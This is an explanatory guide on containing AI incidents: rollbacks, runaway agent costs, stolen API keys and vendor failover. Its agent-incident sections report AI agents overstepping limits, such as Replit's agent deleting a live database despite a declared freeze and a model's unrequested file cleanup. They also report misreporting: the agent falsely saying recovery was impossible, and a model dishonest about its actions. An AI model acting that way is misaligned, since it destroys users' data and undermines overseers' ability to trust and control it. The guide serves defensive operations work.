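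## Containing a misbehaving model

An assistant can harm customers even when nobody has attacked it or stolen anything from it. Suppose the shop releases a new version of its assistant at 10 a.m., with a newer model from vendor A and a shorter system prompt. By noon, the support lead has seen several replies promising compensation for late parcels, which the shop has never offered. The shop has no sender to block or key to revoke. Its security tools may show nothing unusual because, as Microsoft warns, standard monitoring does not detect strange patterns in a model's output or unexpected behaviour after an update.

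If a fault like this follows a known change, the team should by default roll back to the version from before the change. Otherwise, it should restrict the use in which the harm is happening and leave the rest running. But if an agent is damaging files or data, the team should cut off its access first, even if a known update caused the fault, because the agent's next action could do as much harm as the last.

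### Choosing between rollback and restriction

A rollback can work without anyone understanding the fault. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI could not have quickly fixed this combined effect by removing one faulty part, but it could go back to the previous model.

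The rule assumes that the change caused the fault, and timing is better evidence of this when changes are rare. If the shop changes its assistant once a week, an unrelated fault will start within four hours after a change about 2% of the time. If it makes six changes a day, this will happen about 63% of the time. The shop's list of changes must also include edits to policy documents and connected systems, since a colleague who rewrites the returns page may not think of it as changing the assistant.

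As of Tuesday, the shop has made one release this week, and the bad replies began within two hours of it, so the support lead should roll it back.

Restriction is the better choice when nothing has changed, or when so much has changed that nobody knows what to undo. The shop could have the gateway sort emails by topic and answer those about late parcels with a fixed message that links to the delivery policy. Staff could not answer them all by hand. If one email in ten is about a late parcel, that is 240 an hour, and at two minutes each the shop would need eight people. The sorting will miss some emails, such as one about a birthday present that never came, so the shop should also hold any reply that mentions compensation.

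How much to restrict an assistant depends on what it talks about. Microsoft notes that a model giving inaccurate medical guidance poses a different risk from the same model giving inaccurate trivia. If an online pharmacy's assistant starts getting facts wrong, the pharmacy should immediately stop it from answering questions about doses, but might let it keep giving opening hours.

A team that is fairly sure of the cause can use both measures. The shop could turn on the fixed message while the rollback takes effect, then turn the message off once the new replies look right.

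### Rolling back through a gateway

Rollback is quickest when applications do not ask for a particular version of the model. They ask for an alias, a name that the operator can point to any version. The alias should lead to a fixed version, meaning a particular release of the model that the vendor has undertaken not to alter. In the shop, where Tuesday's release is number 42, a rollback has five steps:

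1. The assistant sends every request to the gateway under the alias "support-live".
2. The gateway looks up the alias in a table, which points to release 42, and passes the request to the fixed model version listed there.
3. The support lead changes the entry to release 41. The next request goes to the old version, and nobody has to edit or restart the assistant.
4. Staff deal with conversations that began under release 42, either by draining them or by ending them.
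5. Staff bar release 42 at the gateway, so that a scheduled update cannot bring it back overnight.

Vendors also offer aliases, such as a name that always points to their latest model. If the shop's entries for releases 41 and 42 both contain the vendor's alias, they point to the same model and the third step achieves nothing.

In the fourth step, draining means letting each open conversation finish on the version it started with, and ending means closing it at once. Suppose there are 300 open conversations, averaging three more replies each, and one reply in 50 contains a false promise. Draining them would let through about 18 more false promises, while ending them would make 300 customers start again. The shop might accept 18 false promises of a small payment, but not 18 wrong answers about whether a toy is safe for a baby.

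Moving the open conversations to the old version also carries over the new version's faulty replies, because the gateway sends the earlier replies to the model as part of each conversation. The old version may then repeat a promise that the new one made.

Changing an alias takes seconds if the vendor already has both versions running. Replacing a model takes longer for a company that hosts it on its own servers. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours, which the company attributes to keeping the service stable and avoiding new faults. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) quotes a 29 April post in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones.

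OpenAI had already changed the system prompt the night before the rollback began, which it believes removed much of the harm. A new prompt is a reasonable stopgap for a problem with tone but a poor one for dangerous advice, because the model may not follow it every time.

### Restoring the parts as one set

An alias that controls only the model can undo only part of a release. The shop's assistant also depends on its system prompt, the search index, the filters and the tool definitions (the descriptions of available actions that the application sends to the model). Including the model, that makes five parts, and if each can be either old or new, there are 32 combinations. The shop has run only the all-old and all-new combinations, so rolling back a single part puts customers on a combination that nobody has tried.

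Some of those combinations are harmful in ways that neither release was. Suppose that under the old prompt, the model writes refund amounts in cents, but the new refund tool takes dollars. If the shop restores the prompt but keeps the tool, a $20 refund goes out as $2,000. Search also fails if the shop restores the old embedding model but keeps the new search index. An embedding model turns each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and the index stores those lists. Two embedding models produce different numbers for the same passage, so searching the new index with the old model returns passages that have little to do with the question.

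*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's account of faults in its coding assistant in spring 2026, provides good evidence for restoring the prompt along with the model. Anthropic found its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, too wordy, so it shipped the model with a line in the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but broader tests later found that the line lowered scores on one evaluation by 3% for both Opus 4.7 and its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Returning to the older model while keeping the new prompt would therefore not have fixed the fault.

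The prompt file may not contain every instruction the model receives. In July 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began posting antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to the software that handled posts before they reached the model had added a set of old instructions to each request. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the post it was answering. Going back to an earlier model would have left those instructions in place. A release record therefore needs to include the code that assembles the model's input, as well as the prompt itself.

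The simplest way to keep the parts together is to give each complete set one number and point the alias at that number. Rolling back from release 42 to release 41 then restores all five parts at once. It also removes anything useful that staff added in release 42, which could include an emergency block on a hostile sender. Bankrbot's rewrite dropped its protective rule in a similar way. The shop should keep emergency blocks in a separate list that applies to every release, and it should never restore a revoked key.

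### Where rollback fails

The old version may no longer be available, because vendors retire models and a request for a retired version returns an error. The shop should keep at least one earlier release that vendor A still offers, and check its retirement date whenever the shop makes a new release. If that date has passed, the shop has to restrict the affected use or switch to another vendor.

The vendor may have changed something without telling its customers. OpenAI expected the update that made ChatGPT too flattering to be a subtle change, so it did not announce it in advance, and it admits that its release notes lacked detail. A business whose staff used ChatGPT directly had no alias to repoint and nothing in its records to explain the change. A company with its own gateway can check for this by sending the same saved questions to its old and new releases. If the old release used to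 give good answers and both now give bad ones, the cause is probably something they share, such as the vendor's service.

A rollback also doesn't fix faulty data unless it restores the data as well. If someone has typed the wrong number of days into the returns policy, the old model will quote the wrong number too. Restoring last week's search index would fix that, but it would also bring back last week's prices, so once staff have found the faulty document, it is better to correct only that document.

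Stored memory causes more trouble because it changes with every conversation and isn't part of any release. OpenAI has seen users' stored memories make the flattery worse in some cases, but it has no evidence that this happens broadly. As after a prompt injection, the shop should check the notes saved since 10 a.m. on Tuesday before letting the assistant use them again, because release 41 would read any that promise compensation.

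Finally, a rollback can't undo what the assistant has already done. At one false promise in every 50 replies, about 96 customers had received one in writing by noon. After the Air Canada ruling, the shop should assume it may have to honour some of those promises. It should write to the customers the same day, before any of them turn down another remedy because they expect the money.

### When an agent destroys data

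Lasting damage to other systems is worst when an agent can delete things. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, a platform for writing and running software. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and warned the agent about it 11 times in capital letters. The agent could still reach the live database because the app also used it for development.

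The freeze was only text in the agent's instructions, whereas a read-only database key would have enforced it. Switching to such a key is also the right first action if an agent has started deleting data. It works even if the AI turns out not to be involved, which staff often don't know at first. Japan's AI Safety Institute notes that teams usually detect an AI incident as an ordinary security incident and discover only later that an AI caused it.

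Replit's agent then told Lemkin, wrongly, that it had destroyed every version of the database and that recovery was impossible. Lemkin wrote in a post of 18 July, quoted by LatestLY (2025), that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual. Either way, someone who believed the agent would have given up on data that still existed. SaaStr adds that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups.

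Newer models have the same weakness. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*). In testing, the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued a task without asking permission. After a damaging action, the team should use the database or payment system logs to find out what happened, and check the agent's own account against them.

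Replit has since separated development databases from live ones, but its rollback feature shows how a rollback can restore only part of a project. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes checkpoints that save the project's files, settings, conversation, agent memory and database together. A rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user ticks an extra option, which covers only the development database. The live database needs a separate procedure. Someone who clicked "Rollback" after a deletion like Lemkin's would get the old code back but not the data.

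Restoring a database can also erase good data. If the shop takes 200 orders an hour and restores its order database to a point three hours earlier, it loses 600 orders. It is safer to restore the old data to a separate copy, then move only the missing records into the live system. Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, lets users preview an earlier state in a separate branch without changing the live data. It typically keeps up to seven days of history, so a deletion that nobody notices for eight days may be permanent.

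Some deletions happen too quickly for anyone to contain. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, along with the backups stored beside it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did this in a single call to the hosting company, Railway, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data, but restored it a few days later, apparently in full. It also extended its policy of holding deleted data for 48 hours before erasing it, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Such a delay helps more than a kill switch here, because nobody would notice the deletion and stop the agent within nine seconds.

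Later that year several developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that most cases occurred when users had given the model full access to their computer and turned off the protections that confine it to part of the system (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by changing the setting that records where a user's files are, then deleted the user's real folder by mistake. One developer said that the model had finished the task correctly before it began a cleanup nobody had asked for (quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*). That developer recovered the data from backups.

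Users who heard about the file deletions could have switched to an older model, which might delete files less often, but turning off full access was the better first step because it keeps the model from reaching most files. The drawback is that the agent has to stop and ask for permission more often, which is why many people turn the protections off.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes plans for the far more serious case of an AI system that nobody can control. These plans range from automatic cut-offs to shutting down networks and power supplies.

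### How quickly four companies acted

The dates below come from the companies' and Lemkin's own accounts, some quoted in the press. They show that the choice of action usually mattered less than how quickly it started.

| Incident | Fault begins | First containment step | Fault fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's flattering update | 24 April 2025, when the release began | 27 April: new system prompt | About 29 April: rollback complete |
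| Grok's posts | 7 July 2025, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | 8 July, about 3 p.m.: replies paused | By 11 July: old instructions removed |
| Replit's agent | By 18 July 2025, when Lemkin reported the deletion | None in time to prevent it | Data recovered by 18 July; separate databases introduced from about 20 July |
| Claude Code | 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026 | 7 April: first change undone | 10 and 20 April: other two changes undone |

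OpenAI followed the default move closely. It knew what it had changed, applied a quick partial fix, and then rolled back. Most of the delay came earlier, in the two days after the release that it spent watching how people used the new version. Before the release, its formal tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the model had liked it. Some expert testers had felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

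xAI paused Grok's replies 16 hours after the update. Staff had noticed the bad posts that morning and begun to investigate, so Grok went on posting for at least three more hours. Reversing the previous night's update as soon as they noticed would probably have been quicker, if the people on duty knew about it. They might also have reversed the wrong one. A few days earlier Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had promoted another update as a significant improvement to Grok. Pausing the replies worked regardless of which update was at fault, and little depended on a chatbot that answers posts on a social network. xAI should have paused it sooner and looked for the faulty lines afterwards.

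Claude Code is the hardest of the four for the rollback rule. Anthropic made three changes in six weeks, and each affected different users at different times, so the result looked like a vague general decline:

- On 4 March it lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does, to make the tool respond faster. Users could raise it again themselves, but most kept the default. Anthropic reversed the change after 34 days.
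- On 26 March it introduced a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every step once a session had been idle for over an hour. This made the model forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug from Anthropic's own staff, who needed more than a week to find it. It lasted 15 days.
- On 16 April it added the line that limited the length of replies, which it removed after four days.

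If Anthropic had restored the complete configuration of 3 March when complaints mounted, it would have removed the first two faults without finding either. It would also have withdrawn a month of improvements from every user, including those who had noticed nothing wrong. Tracking down the causes instead was defensible because the tool was producing somewhat worse code, but it would not have been if the tool had been deleting people's files. The API, Anthropic's direct service for developers, was unaffected throughout, so a company that called the same models from its own application would have had nothing to roll back.

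In both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the company's tests missed a fault that users noticed. The shop should therefore let its support lead order a rollback based on complaints alone, such as five reports of the same error within an hour. A mistaken rollback does little harm, since customers just get last week's assistant for a day.

A company can limit the damage further by releasing a new version to a small share of customers first, as Anthropic now plans to do more often, but complaints will be rarer. If release 42 handled 5% of the shop's email, it would make two or three false promises an hour instead of 48, and it could take all day for five customers to complain. For a small release, the shop should have staff read a sample of the replies.

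## Containing runaway usage and cost

An AI system can give correct answers and still cost far more than its owner can afford, or use so much capacity that other users get no answer. By default, the team first rate-limits the account or agent responsible, then sets a hard spending cap. If someone has stolen a key, the team revokes it before doing anything else.

Published playbooks give little help with runaway usage and cost. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre asks in its severity questions whether a system is looping or causing unexpected costs, but none of its containment steps deals with either. The Coalition for Secure AI lists both throttling and revoking leaked keys as containment, though they suit different causes.

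### How usage runs away

| Cause | How it uses up money or capacity | First action |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | An agent keeps repeating a step that fails or never finishes | Throttle the agent, then cap its spending |
| Retry storm | Software resends failed requests, and the extra load makes more of them fail | Stop or slow the retries at the gateway |
| Flood of costly requests | Someone sends long or demanding requests in bulk | Throttle the sender and limit the size of inputs |
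| Model copying | Someone collects enough answers to train an imitation | Throttle the account and look for related ones |
| Stolen key | A thief uses or resells the owner's access | Revoke the key |

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, documented an agent loop that involved no attacker at a financial-services company (Churchill, 2026, *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*). The agent was reconciling entries in the company's accounts when it came across a corrupted empty value, and the formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the value, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour at a cost of about $50,000.

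The agent was spending at least $830 a minute. Throttling it to a tenth of that rate would still have let it spend $5,000 an hour, whereas a $500 cap on each task would have stopped it in about 36 seconds. But the agent could also write to the company's billing databases and was disrupting live transactions, so the team should have cut off its write access before applying either limit, as with any agent that is damaging data.

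A flood of emails costs the sender almost nothing. Suppose someone emails the shop's assistant a 150,000-token attachment. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, reading it costs the shop $1.50, so a thousand such emails cost $1,500. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* calls this "denial of wallet", and its suggested defences include limits on input size and on requests from each source. If the emails come from a thousand addresses, only the size limit helps, because each address stays under the per-source limit.

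Model copying mainly threatens companies that sell access to their own models. The copier may pay for every request, so no cost alarm goes off, and the team has to watch for sudden jumps in the number of queries. If a useful copy takes a million answers, a limit of 1,000 answers a day per account would stretch the work to 1,000 days for one account, but 100 accounts could finish in ten. Attackers already pool accounts to get around billing limits on commercial AI services, according to Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), so throttling one account may achieve little until the team has found the others.

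### Counting tokens as well as requests

A limit on requests works well for an ordinary website, where most pages cost about the same to serve, but the cost of model calls varies much more. At $10 per million tokens, sixty requests of 500 tokens cost a total of $0.30, while sixty requests of 100,000 tokens cost $60. A limit of 60 requests a minute allows both. The accounting agent's calls cost more than $3 each, so it could still have spent about $12,000 an hour under that limit.

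Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that OWASP's 2026 list of risks now calls for cost controls that count tokens, because reasoning models and connected tools can make a single short request very expensive. The list also moved runaway consumption from tenth place to sixth. This is weak evidence that such incidents have become more common, because a vote among practitioners makes up three quarters of the ranking and incident data only a quarter.

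Request limits are still useful. A short request that starts a paid web search uses few tokens but costs money, and thousands of tiny requests can overload the shop's own application.

Tokens are harder to count than requests because the length of a reply is unknown until the model has written it. In Microsoft's cost-control design for agents, software estimates the input, adds the maximum length of the reply, and checks the spending so far before each call. It can then allow, change or halt the call, and it records the true cost afterwards. The shop's gateway should also reserve each call's maximum cost while the call is running, because otherwise 50 simultaneous calls could all be approved against the same remaining dollar.

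### The token bucket

Gateways often enforce rate limits with a token bucket algorithm. Each agent has a bucket that holds up to *B* tokens and refills at *r* tokens a minute. A request for *n* tokens goes through if the bucket holds at least *n*, and the gateway then removes *n* from the bucket. Otherwise, the gateway delays or refuses the request.

The full bucket lets an agent handle a short burst of work, such as one very long complaint, without any delay. If the agent tries to use *d* tokens a minute, and *d* is more than *r*, a full bucket lasts

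$$t = \frac{B}{d-r}$$

minutes. Suppose the bucket holds 100,000 tokens and refills at 20,000 a minute, and a looping agent tries to use 60,000 a minute. The bucket loses 40,000 tokens a minute, so it is empty after 2.5 minutes. From then on the agent gets only the 20,000 tokens a minute that flow in.

Over *T* minutes, the agent can use at most *B* + *rT* tokens. In an eight-hour night, that is 100,000 + 20,000 × 480, or 9.7 million. The table compares this with an agent that has no limit, again at $10 per million tokens.

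| Eight hours of looping | No limit | Token bucket |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens used by one agent | 28.8 million | 9.7 million |
| Cost of one agent | $288 | $97 |
| Cost of 500 agents, each with its own bucket | $144,000 | $48,500 |

The limit cuts the loss by two thirds, but the company still has a $48,500 bill by morning. Once its bucket is empty, each agent spends only $12 an hour, which may not trigger an alarm that monitors agents individually. Together, the agents spend $6,000 an hour until the loop stops.

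The bucket's size also limits how large a single request can be. With these settings, a request for 120,000 tokens can never go through, however long the agent waits. An application that doesn't check for this may keep resending the request.

### Why only a cap ends the loss

A rate limit slows spending, while a cap stops it at a fixed total. If the company sets a combined cap of $5,000 for the 500 agents, they reach it in about 17 minutes without buckets and in 45 minutes with them. Throttling first is better because it gives the team 28 more minutes to find the fault, or to discover that the extra work is genuine, before the cap stops every agent.

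Some settings that look like spending caps don't stop requests. Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spending alerts only notify people. Requests fail at the limit only if the customer has turned on a separate hard limit. Anthropic refuses requests once spending reaches a limit the customer has set, and its error message states when access will resume.

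A prepaid balance can mislead people in the same way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, describes how Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, lost $1,000 over one weekend. Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, adds that Jenkins had set the balance to refill automatically, so whenever it ran out, the account charged another $1,000 to a card and the agent kept running. The loss was small, but no setting limited how much the agent could spend.

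Monthly caps are often too loose for an emergency. A fault on the 1st can use up a company's entire $30,000 monthly cap, leaving it without access to the model until the month ends or someone raises the cap. Adding smaller per-task and hourly caps at the gateway is safer.

The gateway also needs to keep its own count of usage, because billing records can arrive late. In June 2026 a family-run tyre shop in Brazil received a bill for about $14,000 because its Google Maps key also worked for Gemini, Google's AI model. The billing data took ten hours to appear, according to the family's forum post, *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*. A cap that relied on equally late figures would not have stopped the spending during those ten hours.

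### Stolen keys

Theft of model access has led to some of the largest reported bills. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes research by Google's security teams into "LLMjacking", in which criminals use a victim's access to AI models or sell it to others. One seller of stolen keys supplied Jet Night, a service that offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. The seller or its customers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges.

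That is roughly $2,000 a minute. Throttling the key by 90% would have left the thieves spending $12,000 an hour, so the owner should revoke a stolen key at once. Revoking seems to work, because Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, and Google's researchers think these happened when victims found the break-ins and revoked their keys.

If a thief takes the key and calls vendor A directly, the traffic bypasses the shop's gateway and only vendor A can cap it. The shop therefore needs a cap at vendor A as well as at the gateway. Techzine reported that in February 2026 a startup with three developers, which normally spent about $180 a month on Google services, incurred $82,314 in charges in two days after someone misused its key. A working cap of $1,000 would have allowed more than five times its normal monthly spending.

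Cost alarms can also miss the start of a theft. Markovic describes a group that tested stolen keys with requests too small to trigger the victims' alerts. It makes sense to add an alarm for any use of a key that should be idle. On 28 April 2026, someone spent about $6,000 in 40 minutes through a prototype that its owner had not used since November, according to the owner's post, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*. Google's software suspended the project shortly afterwards, but deleting the unused key would have prevented the whole loss.

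The thief may have more than the model key. In the cases Google's teams studied, attackers most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, which may let them create new model keys. The team should revoke that credential too.

### Retries, circuit breakers and concurrency limits

Most applications resend failed requests, which is sensible when the failure is brief. If vendor A goes down for five minutes and the assistant retries an email every second, the assistant sends about 300 requests for that email. Thousands of other customers' applications may be doing the same, and the combined load can keep the vendor down after it has fixed the original fault.

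Increasing the delay between retries prevents most of this. If the assistant waits one second before the first retry and doubles the wait each time, it makes nine attempts in the five minutes. It should also randomize each wait so that requests that failed together don't all retry at once. The number of attempts should have a limit, and only one part of the system should retry. If the assistant, the gateway and the vendor's software library each make up to four attempts, one email can produce 64 calls.

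Retries can cost money even when they return nothing. If the assistant's request times out after 20 seconds but the model takes 30 to reply, the vendor may still finish the reply and charge for it. Four attempts could then incur four charges without returning a reply.

A circuit breaker stops calls to a part that keeps failing. For example, after five failures in a row, it might block all calls for a minute and then let one through as a test. If that call succeeds, normal service resumes. Otherwise, the breaker blocks calls for another minute. *5 Ways to Stop Azure AI Agents from Blowing Your Budget* (Bertram, 2026) recommends a breaker for each tool an agent uses, along with caps on the agent's steps and retries.

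The accounting agent's case shows why an agent needs both a breaker and a step cap. A breaker would have blocked the failing formatting tool, but the agent could have kept making paid calls to the model about the same corrupted value. A cap of 30 steps would have ended the task and passed it to a person. A breaker doesn't help if every step succeeds, as when the shop's assistant kept searching for supplier prices.

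Concurrency limits restrict how many requests can run at the same time. If the limit is ten and each request takes 30 seconds, the system handles at most 20 a minute. If each request takes two minutes, it handles at most five a minute. This is useful for a company that runs a model on its own hardware, because the system automatically handles fewer requests per minute as the work gets heavier. The company should also limit the queue, as OWASP recommends, or the model may end up processing requests from customers who have already left.

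Companies that rent servers often add more automatically as demand rises. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, warns that this hides abuse until the bill crosses some threshold. If the number of servers is capped, abuse slows the service instead of raising the bill without limit, and people notice the slowdown sooner.

### When a limit shuts out customers

A single limit for the whole company is simple to set, but a runaway agent can use it up and leave nothing for anyone else. Suppose vendor A allows the shop 300,000 tokens a minute. Customers' emails need 200,000, and a looping agent in the purchasing department tries to use 600,000. If vendor A accepts requests in proportion to demand, those emails get 75,000 tokens a minute, and the assistant can answer only 15 of the 40 that arrive. An attacker could cause the same outage on purpose.

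The shop can avoid this by limiting the purchasing agent to 50,000 tokens a minute, which leaves enough for every customer. Spending caps also need to be divided between projects. According to Guildwise HQ, an Anthropic workspace (a separate area for one project) with no limit of its own can spend up to the whole organisation's limit, so one experiment could use up the money meant for customer support.

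Failover can make matters worse. Suppose that when vendor A refuses requests, the gateway sends them to vendor B, where the shop has a tested reserve of 100,000 tokens a minute. In the example, vendor A refuses 500,000 tokens a minute, five times that reserve. The loop then uses up the limits at both vendors, and customers still wait.

Failover can also undo a spending cap. If the gateway treats vendor A's refusal as an outage, it moves the loop to vendor B and the shop starts paying there instead. The gateway should count both vendors' charges towards one cap and never fail over when the cap caused the refusal. In a real outage, it should throttle the purchasing agent first and send only customers' emails to vendor B. The reserve covers just half of those emails, so the rest need the contact form.

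## Containing a compromised vendor

When vendor A stops answering, a team's default response is failover, in which the shop's gateway restores service by sending the work to vendor B. Failover does little good if someone has broken into vendor A, because the intruder still has any keys and customer data that vendor A held. After a breach, the default is to suspend the connection as far as the exposure justifies, cancel the secrets shared with the vendor and, if the vendor supplies the model, recheck recent outputs.

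### Telling an outage from a breach

Staff notice an outage quickly because requests time out or return errors. During a breach the service usually works normally, and customers may not hear about it for weeks. A vendor may also shut down a service for a security reason without saying so. Asana's status log, for example, described the shutdown after its data leak as maintenance. The shop should fail over as soon as vendor A goes down, then ask whether security is the reason and check its own account for requests it did not make.

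How much to suspend after a breach depends on what the vendor has:

| What the vendor has | Example in the shop | First action after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the shop or its customers | A service that counts visits to the website | Stop sending data, and warn the people concerned |
| A key to the shop's systems | A chat tool that reads the customer database | Revoke the key at the database |
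| Code running on the shop's machines | The software behind the gateway | Isolate those machines and cancel every secret they held |
| Control over what the model writes | Vendor A | Move the work to vendor B, and have staff approve refunds |

Failover contains the harm only in the last row, and even there it does not correct replies already sent. A vendor can belong in several rows. Vendor A both reads customers' emails and writes the replies, so moving the work to vendor B stops new emails from reaching vendor A, but vendor A still has the old ones.

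### Failover, step by step

The gateway can carry out most of a failover by itself:

1. Detect the outage by counting failed and very slow requests.
2. Stop sending new requests to vendor A, using a circuit breaker, so that customers don't have to wait for each one to time out.
3. Switch the alias to a complete release that uses vendor B's model, with its own prompt and tool definitions.
4. Reduce features to fit vendor B's capacity and to limit the damage if its model makes mistakes.
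5. Test the new arrangement with saved questions, and have staff read some of the first replies.
6. Return to vendor A in stages once it has been stable for a while.

The first step needs a threshold. Suppose the assistant makes 40 calls a minute and 1% of them fail on an ordinary day. If the failures are independent, switching after five failures in a minute would cause a needless switch about once every two weeks, while switching after ten would almost never cause one. In a real outage nearly every call fails, so waiting for ten failures instead of five delays the switch by only about eight seconds. The higher threshold is clearly better here, but real failures tend to come in clusters, so the shop should check its own records before choosing a number.

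The second step, like a sudden stop, can leave a refund half done. If vendor B's model then starts the case over, the unique refund numbers described earlier prevent a double payment only if the application reuses the same number for the second request.

Reducing features can make up for limited capacity. The reserve at vendor B covers only half of the customers' emails. If the shop leaves out stored memories and sends two policy passages instead of five, it might cut each email from about 5,000 tokens to 2,500. Vendor B could then handle every email, though the replies would be less personal. The shop should also switch off refunds until staff have seen how vendor B's model handles real cases.

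Going back to vendor A too early can cause a second outage, because its other customers are returning at the same time and adding load. The shop could send 10% of its requests to vendor A for ten minutes, then half, then all of them, while conversations that began with vendor B finish there. After a breach, the shop needs to know that the service is working and that the intruder is out before it returns.

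### What must be ready beforehand

Besides a contract with vendor B, the shop needs a prompt that works with vendor B's model, because two models can respond quite differently to the same instructions. One might always follow a rule such as "offer a replacement first", while the other might skip it when the customer sounds angry. Staff should run the same saved questions through both models every month, since either vendor may change its model.

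The tools have to match as well. A gateway can translate tool definitions from one vendor's format to the other's, but it can't make the models use the tools in the same way. If a customer leaves out the order number, vendor A's model may ask for it, while vendor B's searches by surname and picks the first result. If vendor A also supplies the embedding model, the assistant can't search its policy documents while vendor A is down, and it can't use vendor B's embedding model to search the existing index. The shop needs a second index or a plain keyword search as a fallback.

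Vendor B may have enough capacity during a test but not during an outage, when many of vendor A's customers move to it at once. Capacity reserved by contract is more reliable than an ordinary account that has sent only a few test requests.

The shop also needs legal permission to send customers' emails to vendor B. Under the GDPR, it needs a contract with any supplier that processes personal data on its behalf, and it may need further safeguards if the data leaves the EU. If the shop handles data for other companies, its agreements with them may require notice before it adds a supplier. Lawyers usually cannot settle this in the first hour of an outage.

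The shop can keep all of this working by sending vendor B a small share of ordinary traffic every day. At 2%, that would be 48 emails an hour, enough to reveal an expired key or a broken tool before the shop depends on vendor B.

A company can also keep the same model and change only the service that runs it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) lists services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the ways customers use Claude. Switching between these services avoids most of the work of adapting prompts and tools. This helps if one provider's cloud has failed, but not if the fault is in the model.

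### How much a second vendor helps

If two vendors fail independently, the service stops only when both are down. With availabilities of *a* and *b*, and a gateway that is available for a share *g* of the time, the availability of the whole is

$$A = g\,[1-(1-a)(1-b)]$$

If two vendors are each available 99.5% of the time and their outages are independent, at least one is available 99.9975% of the time (1 − 0.005²). Routing requests through a gateway with 99.9% availability lowers the total to about 99.90%.

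| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One vendor, called directly | 99.5% | 44 hours |
| Two vendors, with a switch that never fails | 99.9975% | 13 minutes |
| Two vendors behind one gateway | About 99.90% | 9 hours |
| Three vendors behind the same gateway | About 99.90% | 8.8 hours |

A second vendor is worth having even with an imperfect gateway, because it cuts downtime by about 35 hours a year. A third saves only another 13 minutes. The shop would do better to improve the gateway, for example by running a second copy in another data centre. If the gateway were available 99.99% of the time, the service would be down for about an hour a year with two vendors.

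These figures assume that the vendors fail independently. A second vendor reduces downtime much less if both rent servers from the same cloud company, because one failure there can stop them together. If a fifth of each vendor's downtime comes from a shared cause, the expected downtime rises from 13 minutes to almost nine hours, even with a perfect switch.

The calculation also leaves out switching time. If vendor A has 20 outages a year and each failover takes three minutes, customers lose an hour, far more than the 13 minutes in the table.

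Switching vendors does not contain a breach of the gateway. The gateway holds the keys to both vendors and handles every email and reply, so an intruder there sees the same traffic whichever vendor answers. The intruder may also be able to remove the rate limits, blocks and fixed versions that the shop relies on to contain other incidents. The shop therefore needs a way to revoke its keys directly with each vendor, from a machine that the gateway cannot reach. Until it has rebuilt the gateway, the shop can use the contact form or connect directly to one vendor with a separate key that it keeps disabled at other times.

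### OWASP's advice for a breach

OWASP's incident guide gives separate advice on model providers and on the wider supply chain. If a provider is compromised, the guide advises customers to revoke or rotate the keys and tokens for the affected model immediately, and to "suspend or limit" their calls until they can trust the provider again. It then advises them to reassess every output from the period of the breach and ask the provider for a detailed report that includes the root cause.

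The choice between suspending and limiting allows a proportionate response. The guide's supply-chain chapter is stricter about models that a company uses through an API. It calls for cutting off communication with the source, commenting out the code that connects to it and replacing the related secrets. But that chapter is mainly for companies that develop models, and it refers API customers to the advice on providers, which is the better starting point for the shop. Commenting out code also usually requires a new release, so it stops requests more slowly than blocking the vendor at the gateway, which takes seconds.

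If the intruder is still inside the provider's systems, they may be able to take a replacement key too, because the provider creates and stores it in those same systems. If the breach exposed keys, the shop should revoke the old key at once, run on vendor B, and ask for a new key only after vendor A has removed the intruder.

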